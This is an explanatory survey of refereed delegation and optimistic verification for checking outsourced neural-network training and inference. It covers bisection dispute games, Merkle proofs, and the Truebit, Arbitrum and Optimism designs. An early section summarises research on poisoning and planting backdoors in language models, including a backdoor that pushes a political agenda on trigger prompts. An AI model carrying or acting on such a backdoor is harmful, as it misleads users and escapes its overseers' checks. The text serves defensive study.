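# Optimistic and refereed verification of machine learning computation

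## The problem of checking a computation one cannot repeat

Optimistic verification and refereed delegation are related ways to check a computation that one party runs for another. The program is too large for the client's own machines, and the client has no special reason to trust whoever runs it. Both methods need at least two parties capable of running the program. When two of them report different results, a procedure narrows the disagreement to one small step, and a judge with very little computing power recomputes that step to see who got it wrong. Cryptographers developed this approach for ordinary programs on rented cloud servers in the early 2010s. Blockchain developers adopted it later in the decade, and more recently researchers have adapted it to running and training neural networks.

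*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a typical client, an education start-up that wants to fine-tune Llama-70B, which means training the existing language model further on the company's own data. The model consists of 70 billion numbers, called weights, and adjusting them takes hardware that the start-up does not own and expertise it may not have. So it pays a provider, sends over its dataset and instructions, and receives a file of new weights that it has no means of reproducing itself.

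A provider who wants to save money can skip training steps, process less data in each step, or start from a cheaper model than the contract specifies. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists these cheats alongside forged records. A plausible graph of falling error proves little, since the provider can make up the numbers. A malicious provider can slip in training examples that spread misinformation, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a backdoor that pushes a political agenda in response to particular prompts.

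Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) backdoored every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, by adding 250 malicious documents to the training data; 100 documents were not enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run, and that the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment does not show that so few documents could install a subtler backdoor in a much larger model.

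It is hard to know how often providers cheat on fine-tuning, because their clients cannot tell. There is better evidence about inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known language models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test of whether the advertised model was answering. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprint test gives only probabilistic evidence, and Zhang and colleagues do not generalize to resellers they did not test or make claims about anyone's intent. Unofficial resellers are also presumably less trustworthy than large cloud companies, but the motive to cheat is not unique to them. As Miao, Huang and colleagues observe in *Is Your LLM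 Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a seller who bills for an expensive model and serves a cheaper one profits from the difference, and has historically run little risk of detection.

Testing the finished model can catch some cheating. Miao and colleagues can usually detect that one model has been entirely replaced by another with 250 short requests, which cost at most about five US cents for the models they priced. But their test compares the suspect service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer, and nobody has a trusted copy of a model that the start-up has only just commissioned. Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that evaluations for bad behaviour cover only the threats a tester already knows about. Such evaluations also cannot show whether the provider followed the agreed procedure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine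 Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious training provider can, in a variety of settings, plant a backdoor that the client cannot detect. The client therefore has reason to want to check the training itself.

### One honest party instead of a majority

A client that cannot run the program can pay several providers to run it and compare their results. The naive way to choose between differing results is a majority vote. Suppose the start-up hires five providers, and three return one file of weights while two return another, so the file from the three wins. If those three colluded, or all rented machines in the same compromised data centre, the wrong file wins and the two honest providers have no way to object. To withstand f dishonest providers, a vote needs f + 1 honest ones to outnumber them, or 2f + 1 in all.

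A vote also discards useful information. If two parties run the same program from the same starting point and get different results, their computations must have diverged at some step, and anyone can redo that step to expose an error by at least one of them. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) built a protocol in which a weak client delegates its computation to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The number of dishonest servers doesn't matter, because the client checks a step instead of counting votes. The protocol works for any efficiently computable function, and they tested a prototype for Windows programs on live clouds. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011), by the same three researchers, calls this arrangement Refereed Delegation of Computation.

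Assuming one honest provider is weaker than assuming an honest majority, but the assumption can still fail. If every provider returns the same wrong file, no disagreement arises and the client accepts it. If all the providers are dishonest but return different wrong files, *Verde*, a dispute protocol for neural networks (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), exposes all but one provider, and the client accepts that provider's wrong file.

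Four roles recur in this literature. The client wants the computation done. A provider runs it and claims a result, and a challenger reruns it and disputes that result. The referee settles the dispute; everyone must be able to trust the referee, who may however be very weak. Srivastava and colleagues have in mind a judge who can manage perhaps one pass through the training data, and who can penalize the provider for wrong training or the challenger for a false alarm. In Verde the client can referee its own dispute. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, a system for using neural networks on blockchains, give the job to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain itself and can hold and pay out money. The names vary a good deal from paper to paper:

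| Role | Arun and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues | Conway and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | client | client | requester |
| Provider | trainer | trainer | submitter, server |
| Challenger | another trainer | auditor | verifier, validator |
| Referee | referee | judge | smart contract |

Refereed delegation and optimistic verification differ in how many providers run the job when nothing goes wrong. In refereed delegation, the client hires two or more providers and all of them run every job, so each can challenge the others. The client therefore always pays for at least twice the computation. In optimistic verification, one provider runs the job and posts a result, which stands unless a challenger disputes it within a fixed period called the challenge window. In opML, the provider and challenger each deposit money beforehand as a bond, and a party that gives an incorrect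 result loses its bond.

Optimistic verification takes less computation when nobody objects, because it does not require a second run. However, the client has to wait for the challenge window to close, and a false result becomes final unless an honest party checks it unprompted and challenges it in time. Srivastava and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the client call in a challenger when the model starts to behave suspiciously. Either way, a successful challenger produces a fraud proof, which shows the referee that a result contains a wrong step. A validity proof, by contrast, is a cryptographic certificate of correctness that the provider supplies with the result, so no challenger is needed.

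### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The disputed files are many gigabytes, and a weak referee may have trouble storing them, so the parties exchange hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hashing a large model is quick compared with training one. Arun and colleagues report around 15 seconds for the training state of an 8-billion-parameter model. Finding two different inputs with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computing, a property called collision resistance, so parties with matching hashes can conclude that they have the same file.

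A hash can serve as a commitment. Suppose a provider sends the client the hash of its records on Monday and learns on Tuesday which part of the work the client will inspect. The provider cannot then alter that part undetected, because the altered records would not match Monday's hash. If the data are easy to guess, an outsider could recover them by hashing guesses until one matches. Mixing a random number into each commitment, as Xia and colleagues do, prevents this.

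A single hash has the drawback that checking one item in a file against it takes the whole file. A Merkle tree gets round this. Take four items A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function and | for joining two strings end to end. The provider first hashes each item to get hA, hB, hC and hD, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

- hAB = H(hA | hB)
- hCD = H(hC | hD)
- root = H(hAB | hCD)

The provider publishes only the root. If it later needs to show that C is the third item, it sends C and a membership proof, which consists of the hashes hD and hAB. The referee hashes C, joins the result with hD and hashes again to get hCD. It then joins hAB with hCD, hashes once more, and compares the result with the published root. To pass off a different item as C, the provider would have to find a hash collision.

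Doubling the number of items adds only one hash to the proof. Conway and colleagues put the entire memory of a simulated computer into a tree with 27 levels and 32-byte leaves. The 2^27 leaves hold 4 gigabytes, and a proof about any one of them needs 27 hashes.

### Traces, computational graphs and training steps

Finding where two computations diverge requires dividing them into steps. A trace is the sequence of states that a computation passes through from input to output. For example, a program that starts from 3, adds 4, doubles the result and subtracts 5 has the trace 3, 7, 14, 9. Suppose a dishonest party reports 3, 7, 15, 10. The two traces agree at the start and disagree at the end, so there is a first state on which they differ. The referee needs only the state before it, 7, and the instruction "double" to see that 15 is wrong. The referee has to check the *first* difference because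 a later step can be correct even when its input is wrong, as in the dishonest party's subtraction from 15 to 10. Xia and colleagues note that the same is true of training, where every step after a corrupted one may follow correctly from the corrupted state.

Conway and colleagues write the general case as S_i = VM(S_(i−1)), where S_i is the state after i instructions and VM is the rule by which the machine executes one instruction. If two parties share the initial state S_0 but end with different states S_n and S′_n, then for some k they agree on state k − 1 and disagree on state k. Bisection finds that k by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch of the trace.

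Single machine instructions are a suitable unit for ordinary programs, but neural networks have a coarser natural unit, the operator, which is one operation on arrays of numbers (tensors), such as a matrix multiplication. A computational graph represents the network as operators connected by the data that flows between them. A toy network that computes max(0, wx + b) has three operators: a multiplication, an addition and a maximum. With w = 2, x = 3 and b = −1, the multiplication outputs 6, the addition outputs 5, and the maximum leaves 5 unchanged. In a real model w and x are large arrays and the graph is far longer, but two parties can still list its operators in a fixed order, with each operator after those that supply its inputs. They can then go down the list and compare hashes of the outputs, much as they would compare the states of a trace.

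Training repeats one kind of step many times over. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of examples and measures its error, the loss. The backward pass works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The optimizer update then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Consider a model with a single weight w = 2 that predicts wx, and one training example with x = 3 and correct answer 9:

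- Forward pass: the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6, and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9.
- Backward pass: the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18.
- Optimizer update: with a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

The model now predicts 6.54, closer to 9. A provider who reports w = 2 after this step has skipped the update, and one who reports 2.72 has used four times the agreed learning rate.

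A whole training run is then a trace in which each training step produces the next state. Each state must contain the weights and everything else that affects the next step. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages of past gradients for each weight. Xia and colleagues also save the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step count and the place reached in the dataset. If a saved state lacks any of these, a rerun from it can differ from the original run even if the saved weights were correct. Even when run honestly, machines of different makes can produce results that differ in the last digits because of rounding, and the smallest difference makes the hashes mismatch.

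### What a correct run establishes

If the start-up's provider did everything properly and an honest challenger reran the job and got the same hash, the start-up knows that a specified program ran on specified inputs: this base model, this dataset in this order, these settings, this many steps. That rules out the skipped steps, the cheaper model and the secretly added data. A matching hash does not show whether the model is good or safe. If the start-up's own dataset already contained a few hundred poisoned documents, an honest provider would train the backdoor into the model, the challenger would reproduce it exactly, and no dispute would arise. Xia and colleagues' audit does not cover harmful data to which the client itself has committed, and they add that passing the audit does not establish the quality of the final model.

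The same limit holds for a model built to be checked. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model with 1.6 billion parameters together with its training data, code and regular checkpoints, so that anyone can replay any step of its pretraining and compare the result bit for bit. They acknowledge that this "does not eliminate biases from the model". An auditor can establish which data went in, and so can catch a backdoor that depends on undisclosed data. Donaghy and colleagues also write that the auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This seems too strong, because the training data run to hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an auditor who knows every document in them may still have little idea what the model learned.

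## Finding the first step on which two parties disagree

Canetti and colleagues described their refereed delegation protocol for Turing machines in 2011 and again in a journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates it for an ordinary computer with memory and registers, which is easier to follow. Everyone starts with the same program and initial state. Each provider runs the program to the end, builds a Merkle tree over the machine's entire final state, and sends the referee the root. If the roots match, the referee accepts the result.

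If the roots differ, the referee starts a binary search. It tracks a state in the trace on which the providers agree, at first the initial state, and a later one on which they differ, at first the final state. In each round, it asks both providers for the Merkle root of their state halfway between these two, which serves as a commitment to that state. If the roots match, the midpoint becomes the new agreed state; otherwise, it becomes the new disputed state. When the agreed and disputed states are one step apart, the search stops and the referee checks that step.

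### An example with 16 steps

For example, a program adds the numbers 1 to 16 to a running total, one per step. Its state is the total and a counter for the next number. The correct final total is 136. A dishonest provider adds 12 instead of 11 at step 11, does every other step correctly, and reports 137.

| Round | State compared | Honest total | Dishonest total | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
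| 1 | 8 | 36 | 36 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 78 | 79 | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 66 | 67 | 11 |

The providers send only hashes of these states, and the referee learns only whether the hashes match. After four rounds, the referee asks for state 10 in full, checks it against the hash that both providers sent, and adds 11 to 55, which is the only one of the sixteen additions it has to do. The result is 66, so the provider who committed to 67 loses.

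The dishonest provider can misreport its states during the search. It could send a made-up hash for state 8, which would direct the search to the first eight steps, or it could give the correct value of 78 for state 12, which would move its error into the last four. It can make the search end at any of the 16 steps, but wherever the search ends, the provider has accepted the correct state before that step and rejected the correct state after it.

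Two traces can also diverge, agree again and then diverge a second time, so the search may find a later divergence than the first. This is harmless because the referee only needs a step whose input both providers accept and whose output they dispute. Providers may disagree about the length of the computation as well. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), a system for outsourcing computations over large public logs such as the Bitcoin blockchain, searches only up to one step past the end of the shorter trace. If the traces agree for the whole length of the shorter one, the client checks whether the program should have stopped there.

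### Checking a step without the whole state

The state in the example is two numbers, but a real machine's state may take up gigabytes, which a weak referee cannot load. The referee doesn't need to load all of it, because a single instruction reads and writes only a few words of memory. One of the providers sends an access log, which lists each of these reads and writes with a membership proof for the word.

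Suppose that the memory holds four words, 5, 7, 0 and 9, and the disputed instruction adds the first two and stores the sum in the third. Write h1 to h4 for the hashes of the words, h12 for the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and h34 for the hash of h3 and h4 joined together. The log then has three entries:

- read word 1: value 5, with h2 and h34
- read word 2: value 7, with h1 and h34
- write word 3: old value 0, with h4 and h12

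The referee checks each entry against the agreed root to confirm that the words were 5, 7 and 0. It adds 5 and 7 itself, replaces the 0 with 12, and hashes upwards with the same h4 and h12. This gives the root of the correct next state, although the referee never received the 9. In Nehab and Teixeira's version, the provider who sent the log wins if this root matches the one it committed to. Otherwise, the other provider wins.

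A real machine also has to look up the next instruction, and the log includes the same kind of proof for those reads. With a memory tree the size of opML's, the hashes in each entry total 864 bytes, so checking a step with a handful of memory accesses requires a few kilobytes of data.

### Rounds, messages and repeated work

Finding the first disagreement in a trace of n steps takes about log2(n) rounds, so doubling the length of a program adds one round. The largest program that Nehab and Teixeira tested runs for 10,248,000,888 instructions. A two-party dispute over it would take 34 rounds. Each provider would send 34 hashes in total, a little over a kilobyte, and the referee would then execute one instruction.

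The providers do more work than the referee. A provider that kept only its final result has to run the program again to find its state at the halfway point. If it saves the latest agreed state and restarts from there each time, the reruns cover at most half the program, then a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to less than one extra run. It must also hash its memory in every round. For a program with t steps, s words of memory and hashes of size k, Nehab and Teixeira put a provider's total work on the order of t + ks log t, and the referee's on the order of k log t + k log s. None of this work is needed when the providers agree. For that case, *Specular* (2022), a design for executing blockchain transactions, counts no extra computation for either the servers or the client.

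A provider can shorten disputes by storing hashed records of the trace as it computes. Van den Hooff and colleagues have their servers do this because a single dispute under the original protocol can last as long as the computation itself. The records take up disk space, about 365 gigabytes for a computation over 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin blocks.

The number of rounds can also come down if each round does more. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, consider splitting the disputed stretch into c parts instead of two, which takes log(n)/log(c) rounds. Each provider then sends c − 1 hashes per round, one for every point where two parts meet, and the search continues in the part where the first difference appears. For a trace of 2^30 steps, about a billion, and 32-byte hashes, the figures are:

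| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes from each provider | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 8 | 10 | 70 | 2.2 kilobytes |
| 32 | 6 | 186 | 6 kilobytes |
| 1,024 | 3 | 3,069 | 98 kilobytes |
| 32,768 | 2 | 65,534 | 2.1 megabytes |

Finishing in a single round would take more than a billion hashes, or 34 gigabytes. The best number of rounds depends on how long each one takes. If the referee gives the providers an hour for each reply, 30 rounds can last more than a day, while six rounds last at most six hours, and the extra five kilobytes would rarely matter. Using far fewer rounds is less attractive because it requires more points, and the providers must hash their state at each one. With a large memory, this extra work soon outweighs the time saved.

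### Why an honest provider cannot lose

Suppose that one provider is honest and the other has committed to a different final state. They agree on the initial state, an assumption that *BoLD* (2024), a later dispute protocol for blockchains, states explicitly, along with an agreed rule for getting from each state to the next. Each round of the search finds a shorter stretch where the providers still agree on the first state and differ on the last, until only the step from some state k − 1 to state k is left.

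Both providers sent the same hash for state k − 1, and it is the hash of the true state because one of them is honest. If the hash function is collision resistant, nobody can find a different state, or a different value for any word of the state, that fits this hash. The referee therefore works from true values whichever provider supplies them, because a log with false values fails the check against the root.

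The program must also be deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one correct successor. The honest provider committed to the hash of that successor. The referee computes the same successor and rules against the dishonest provider, who committed to a different hash.

All this assumes that the honest provider answers in time. The referee needs a deadline, since otherwise a dishonest provider could avoid defeat by never replying. Van den Hooff and colleagues therefore count a server as wrong if it stops responding or sends a malformed answer. This includes an honest server that loses its connection, because the client cannot tell it from a dishonest one. They prove that if the client can reach an honest server, that server can compute every answer quickly, even when an adversary has chosen the input data to make this hard, and that the client will then reject it only with negligible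 probability.

Determinism is the hardest of these assumptions to meet for neural networks, because honest machines may round differently. The search would then lead to a step that both providers carried out honestly, and the referee would rule against whichever one rounded differently from the referee. In ordinary programs, nondeterminism usually comes from clocks, random numbers and data fetched over a network. The Cartesi Machine, the simulated computer on which Nehab and Teixeira ran their tests, excludes all of these, so the same initial state leads to the same sequence of states on any host.

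The two parties must also start from the same state, which includes the input data. If a client sent slightly different datasets to two honest providers, each would compute a correct result for the data it had, and they would disagree from state 0. The referee can prevent this by publishing the hash of the initial state before anyone starts work.

### When both providers lie

The correctness argument relies on an honest provider to guarantee that the agreed state before the disputed step is true. Two dishonest providers can agree on a false state. In the running-total program, suppose both report 56 for state 10, where the true total is 55. One then correctly adds 11 and gets 67, while the other adds 12 and gets 68. If they make no more mistakes, their final totals are 137 and 138. The search proceeds as before and ends at step 11, where the referee adds 11 to the agreed 56 and gets 67. It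 correctly rejects the second provider but accepts the first provider's total of 137, when the true total is 136.

Both providers may get the disputed step wrong. Van den Hooff and colleagues have the client compare the correct next state with both claims and reject both servers if neither matches. The two-party rule in Nehab and Teixeira tests only one provider's claim, so if that claim fails, the other provider wins without its claim being tested. This is safe only if one of the two is honest, since the untested provider must then be the honest one.

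A verdict proves that the loser made an error, but it does not show that the winner computed correctly unless the client has another reason to think one of the two was honest. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, accept that the referee's answer may be arbitrary when both parties are dishonest. They try to avoid this by setting the payments so that each party earns the most by computing honestly.

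### More than two providers

A client can lower the risk that every provider is dishonest by hiring more of them. Canetti and colleagues extended the protocol to more than two providers. The referee searches for a step where all remaining providers agree on the state before it but report at least two different states after it. Each provider then sends an access log to support its claim, and the referee removes every provider whose log fails. The referee repeats this until the remaining providers agree on the final state.

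In the earlier example of the start-up with five providers, three collude on a wrong file. Under elimination, the referee finds the first step on which the three disagree with the other two. All three fail the check at that step, so only the two honest providers remain, and the size of the coalition gives it no advantage.

Each pass removes at least one provider, so p providers need at most p passes. But dishonest providers who all cheat at different steps can force nearly that many, and an honest provider may have to take part in every pass. Knockout matches between pairs would be quicker, taking only about log2(p) rounds if many matches run at once. Van den Hooff and colleagues suggest such a tournament for their servers.

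Nehab and Teixeira found a flaw in the simplest version of this idea. Suppose an honest provider and a saboteur both commit to the correct final state, and a third provider commits to a false one. Because the first two agree on the result, the referee treats them as a team and lets the saboteur answer for both. The saboteur sends a false hash for an intermediate state and deliberately loses the dispute, which makes the honest provider lose too. Letting both answer does not solve the problem, because they may contradict each other about the intermediate states, and the referee then has a second dispute to settle within the first.

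Their solution is for each provider to commit at the outset to its entire trace, using a Merkle tree in which each leaf is the hash of one state. Kong and colleagues use a similar tree. Providers with the same root form a team, and every answer during the search must include a proof that it matches the root. A saboteur on the team can no longer give a false answer on its behalf, and if the saboteur stays silent, the honest member can answer instead.

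Hashing the state after every instruction would make long programs very slow. Nehab and Teixeira therefore begin with a sparse tree that records one state in every 2^24 (about 17 million). When two teams disagree about a stretch between recorded states, their members commit to finer trees for that stretch alone, with states 2^14 steps apart, then 2^7, then one. If members of a team disagree with each other during this process, the team splits.

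Nehab and Teixeira tested the tournament on the program with ten billion instructions, which calculates electricity bills for 100 households, with one honest party against 300 dishonest ones. Running the program took 109 seconds, or 250 seconds when also building the sparse tree. The honest party won after 128 minutes, with all 301 participants sharing one 48-core machine. Nehab and Teixeira estimate that it would have taken about 72 minutes if each participant had its own core. The tournament has nine rounds, whereas the elimination procedure could have required up to 300 passes against the same opponents.

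### The Quin prototype

Canetti and colleagues built a Windows prototype called Quin, which runs unmodified x86 programs and keeps the running program's memory in a Merkle tree. After trying several parameter settings, they judged the system practical and efficient for both the client and the servers.

Quin is inefficient with data that keeps growing. An x86 program can change any part of its memory, so a slight change in the input can alter the whole trace, and the servers must then run everything again. Van den Hooff and colleagues designed VerSum to avoid this. It accepts only programs made of functions without side effects, and records the trace as a sequence of function calls and results. If a function has already run on the same arguments, the server can copy that part of the old trace into the new one. VerSum's servers could process a new Bitcoin block within seconds, and one arrives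 about every ten minutes. However, programmers have to write in this restricted style, whereas Quin accepts programs as they are.

### A protocol with one round

For some computations, Canetti and colleagues showed that the client does not need to search. In their one-round protocol, the client sends each server a single message and works out the correct answer from the replies, again provided that one server is honest. The protocol is statistically sound, meaning that even a server with unlimited computing power can fool the client only with a very small probability, whereas bisection is secure only against opponents who cannot find hash collisions. At the time, no known one-round protocol with a single server was statistically sound.

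*Refereed delegation of computation* gives the protocol only for log-space uniform NC circuits. NC circuits are shallow, so many processors working in parallel could finish the computation in very few consecutive steps. "Log-space uniform" means that a program with a tiny amount of memory can generate the circuit's description. The protocol relies on arithmetization, which turns logical operations into algebra. "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so a claim about a circuit becomes a claim about polynomials. A long training run is a poor fit for shallow circuits because each step needs the weights from the one before. Bisection, by contrast, works for any program that the providers can run in a reasonable time.

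### Refereed games before delegation

The arithmetization in the one-round protocol extends 1997 work by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, and the whole approach owes much to the refereed games they studied. In a refereed game, two powerful players argue opposite sides of a question before a weak referee, who must decide which of them is right. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) traces the idea back to a 1988 paper by Feige and others. Complexity theorists wanted to know how hard a question such a referee could settle. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts that Feige and Kilian showed the referee can, with enough turns, settle any question that a computer could answer in exponential time.

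A result like this has little direct use for someone renting a server, because it doesn't keep the honest player's work within practical limits. Kong and colleagues, who base their dispute procedure on Feige and Kilian's game, note that the original requires a lot of work from that player. According to Nehab and Teixeira, the first dispute algorithm of this type also needed private channels between the referee and each party, until collision-resistant hashing made them unnecessary. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum reduced the honest provider's work to roughly that of running the program, plus some hashing. Others have since used the method on blockchains, and *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* proves the security of versions for two and for n servers with a contract as referee. One of the protocols from the 2013 article is now in commercial use, according to Canetti, Linder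 and Wagaman.

They also point out that these protocols verify a fully specified, deterministic computation on inputs that the client can read in full. Deciding which of two opaque models makes fewer errors is a different kind of problem, because the client may not know the models' code and cannot go through all possible inputs. Their own protocol for this problem still uses a similar search. One prover states a total over all 2^d possible inputs of d bits, along with a subtotal for each half. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false, and the other prover points to it. After d rounds of halving, a single input remains, and the client checks the claim about it with one query. The client's work stays small, but without special knowledge of the models, the provers may need time exponential in d.

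## Dispute games on blockchains: Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism

When a client referees its own dispute, the providers have to trust it to apply the rules and pay the winner. Strangers online may have no referee they all trust, but a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers, can fill this role. On Ethereum, these computers also run programs called smart contracts and must agree on the results. A contract can record each party's hashes in an order that nobody can later change, check whether replies meet their deadlines, and hold the bonds until it pays them out.

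The drawback is that all these computers repeat every computation. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and caps the gas that each block of transactions can use. In *Arbitrum*, Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) estimated that the entire network could compute about 1,600 hashes per second under this cap, while a 2013 laptop could compute 1.7 million.

Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that simply raising the cap would have been risky. Ethereum then relied on miners, who raced to add the next block. Miners who spent a long time checking other people's transactions fell behind, so they had a reason to skip long checks. A contract can therefore referee a large computation only if it checks a tiny part of it. Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism all narrow a dispute to a single machine instruction.

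### Truebit

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit for contracts that need the result of a computation too large for Ethereum. The client posts a task and a reward, and a lottery picks one provider, called the Solver. Anyone who has paid a deposit can then challenge the Solver's answer.

The resulting "verification game" searches the trace by dividing it into several parts each round, but only the Solver posts Merkle roots. The challenger replies with the number of the first root that differs from its own. If the challenger points to the wrong part, the search ends at a step that the Solver carried out correctly, and the challenger loses.

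At the end of the game, the contract executes the disputed step, using membership proofs from the Solver. This takes about four kilobytes of data for a memory with a billion cells and 256-bit hashes, according to Teutsch and Reitwießner's formula.

The contract and the parties must execute each instruction in exactly the same way, since even a slight difference could make an honest party lose its deposit. Canetti and colleagues had used the x86 processor for Quin, but Teutsch and Reitwießner considered it far too complicated for this purpose. They chose Google's simpler Lanai design and planned to put an interpreter for it in a contract. The Solver can normally run the task as native code on ordinary hardware and needs the interpreter only in a dispute.

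If the Solver wins, it receives half of the challenger's deposit, and the other half goes into a common fund. If the challenger wins, it receives up to half of the Solver's deposit, and the client gets its money back. The client also pays a tax to fund the checking and refereeing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate this tax at five to fifty times the cost of the task. They doubt that anyone would check for nothing, so Truebit forces occasional wrong answers and rewards whoever spots them.

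The Truebit paper warns that the general game becomes inefficient, and so less secure, for tasks with very large amounts of data. It suggests special games for common operations and gives one for matrix multiplication. Suppose a row of the first matrix is (1, 2, 3) and a column of the second is (4, 5, 6). The corresponding entry of the product is 4 + 10 + 18 = 32, but the Solver claims 33. The challenger names this entry and publishes the running totals 0, 4, 14 and 32. The contract checks that they start at 0 and do not end at 33. The Solver must then point to a total that does not follow from the one before it, and loses because there is none.

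This game takes two rounds for matrices of any size. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the contract does only one. However, the challenger must publish 4,097 running totals.

### Arbitrum

Truebit lets anyone challenge a result. In Arbitrum's original design, whoever creates a program names a set of managers, and only they can propose or dispute its results. One honest manager is enough to keep the program running correctly, so users need to trust at least one manager, and they can serve as that manager themselves.

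The program runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The blockchain stores a hash of the machine's state, a hash of its incoming messages, and its balance. To advance the machine, a manager makes an assertion, which is a claim that a certain number of instructions will take the machine from one state hash to another. The assertion also lists any messages and payments the machine sends during those instructions. If all the managers sign the assertion, the blockchain accepts it at once without running the program. If only one signs, that manager must attach a deposit, and the assertion must survive a challenge window.

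In the bisection, the asserting manager splits its claim in half each round, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. Once the dispute is down to one instruction, the asserting manager must supply a one-step proof that the blockchain can check. The winner recovers its deposit and takes half of the loser's, and the other half goes to the miners for their work as referees.

The blockchain discards a challenged assertion even if the manager who made it wins the dispute. Otherwise, a manager could post a false assertion and have an accomplice challenge it. The accomplice would steer the search to a correctly executed instruction and lose on purpose, and the blockchain would accept the false result. This rule means that a manager who wins honestly has to submit the assertion again.

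Kalodner and colleagues designed Arbitrum's virtual machine to keep one-step proofs short. In Truebit, the proof gets longer as the memory's Merkle tree grows. Arbitrum's machine keeps data in tuples instead of one large block of memory. A tuple holds up to eight values, which can include other tuples, and is hashed as it is created. The instructions still to be run are in a stack, with the next one on top. To prove an addition, the manager reveals the "add" instruction, the two numbers on top of the data stack, and hashes that stand for everything else. The proof never exceeds a small fixed size, however large the program is.

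This makes some programs longer, because a program that needs a large memory has to build it as a tree of tuples and walk down the tree for each lookup. Reaching one of 2^27 cells takes at least nine instructions instead of one. But even a trace ten times as long would add only three or four rounds to a dispute.

On the same 2013 laptop, the prototype ran 970,000 hashes per second, more than half the native speed. This test favours Arbitrum, because Arbitrum's virtual machine has a built-in hash instruction that runs as native code. Another test used a contract that held money for two parties until a third decided who should get it. The contract ran 2,897 instructions and put only 1,260 bytes on the blockchain.

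Arbitrum later became a rollup, a blockchain that executes its transactions outside Ethereum but publishes their data there, so that anyone can recompute the results. In the 2020 talk *Arbitrum 2.0*, Felten called it the first working rollup for general smart contracts.

### Optimism's fault dispute game

Optimism develops software for rollups, including its own, OP Mainnet. To withdraw money from OP Mainnet to Ethereum, a user must prove to a contract on Ethereum that the rollup's records support the withdrawal. The contract relies on proposers, who post output roots. An output root is a hash that commits to the rollup's full state after a given block. If the contract accepted a false output root, a thief could withdraw other people's money.

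Optimism's technical specification *Fault Dispute Game* gives the rules for disputing an output root. Anyone can join a dispute at any stage by posting a claim with a bond. Each claim is a hash for one point in the rollup's history, and replies to it go one level deeper in a tree. A player who thinks a claim is wrong attacks it by posting a hash for an earlier point. A player who agrees with a claim but thinks the traces diverge later defends it by posting a hash for a later point. A defence also opposes the other side, because it disputes the conclusion that side wants to draw from the claim.

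The players use the upper levels of the tree to find the first disputed block, and the lower levels to find the first disputed instruction in the program that checks that block. They don't need to produce a trace of machine instructions until they have narrowed the dispute to one block.

Each side has a chess clock that starts with three and a half days, according to OP Labs' *The game's afoot*, written by one of the system's developers before its launch. A new claim inherits the time on its grandparent, which is normally the same side's previous claim on that branch. If little time remains, the contract adds a fixed extension, which it doubles when the dispute moves from blocks to instructions because the players then have to run the program.

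### One disputed claim, from output root to instruction

A small version of the game has four blocks and eight instructions. Everyone accepts the output root for block 100. A dishonest proposer has correct roots for blocks 101 and 102 but false ones for 103 and 104, and posts its root for block 104. The top of the tree is position 1. An attack on a claim at position n goes to position 2n, and a defence to position 2n + 2.

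| Move | Player | Type | Position | What the hash describes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | Opening claim | 1 | Block 104 | No |
| 2 | Challenger | Attack | 2 | Block 102 | Yes |
| 3 | Proposer | Defence | 6 | Block 103 | No |
| 4 | Challenger | Attack | 12 | Machine after instruction 8 | Yes |
| 5 | Proposer | Attack | 24 | Machine after instruction 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Challenger | Defence | 50 | Machine after instruction 6 | Yes |
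| 7 | Proposer | Attack | 100 | Machine after instruction 5 | No |

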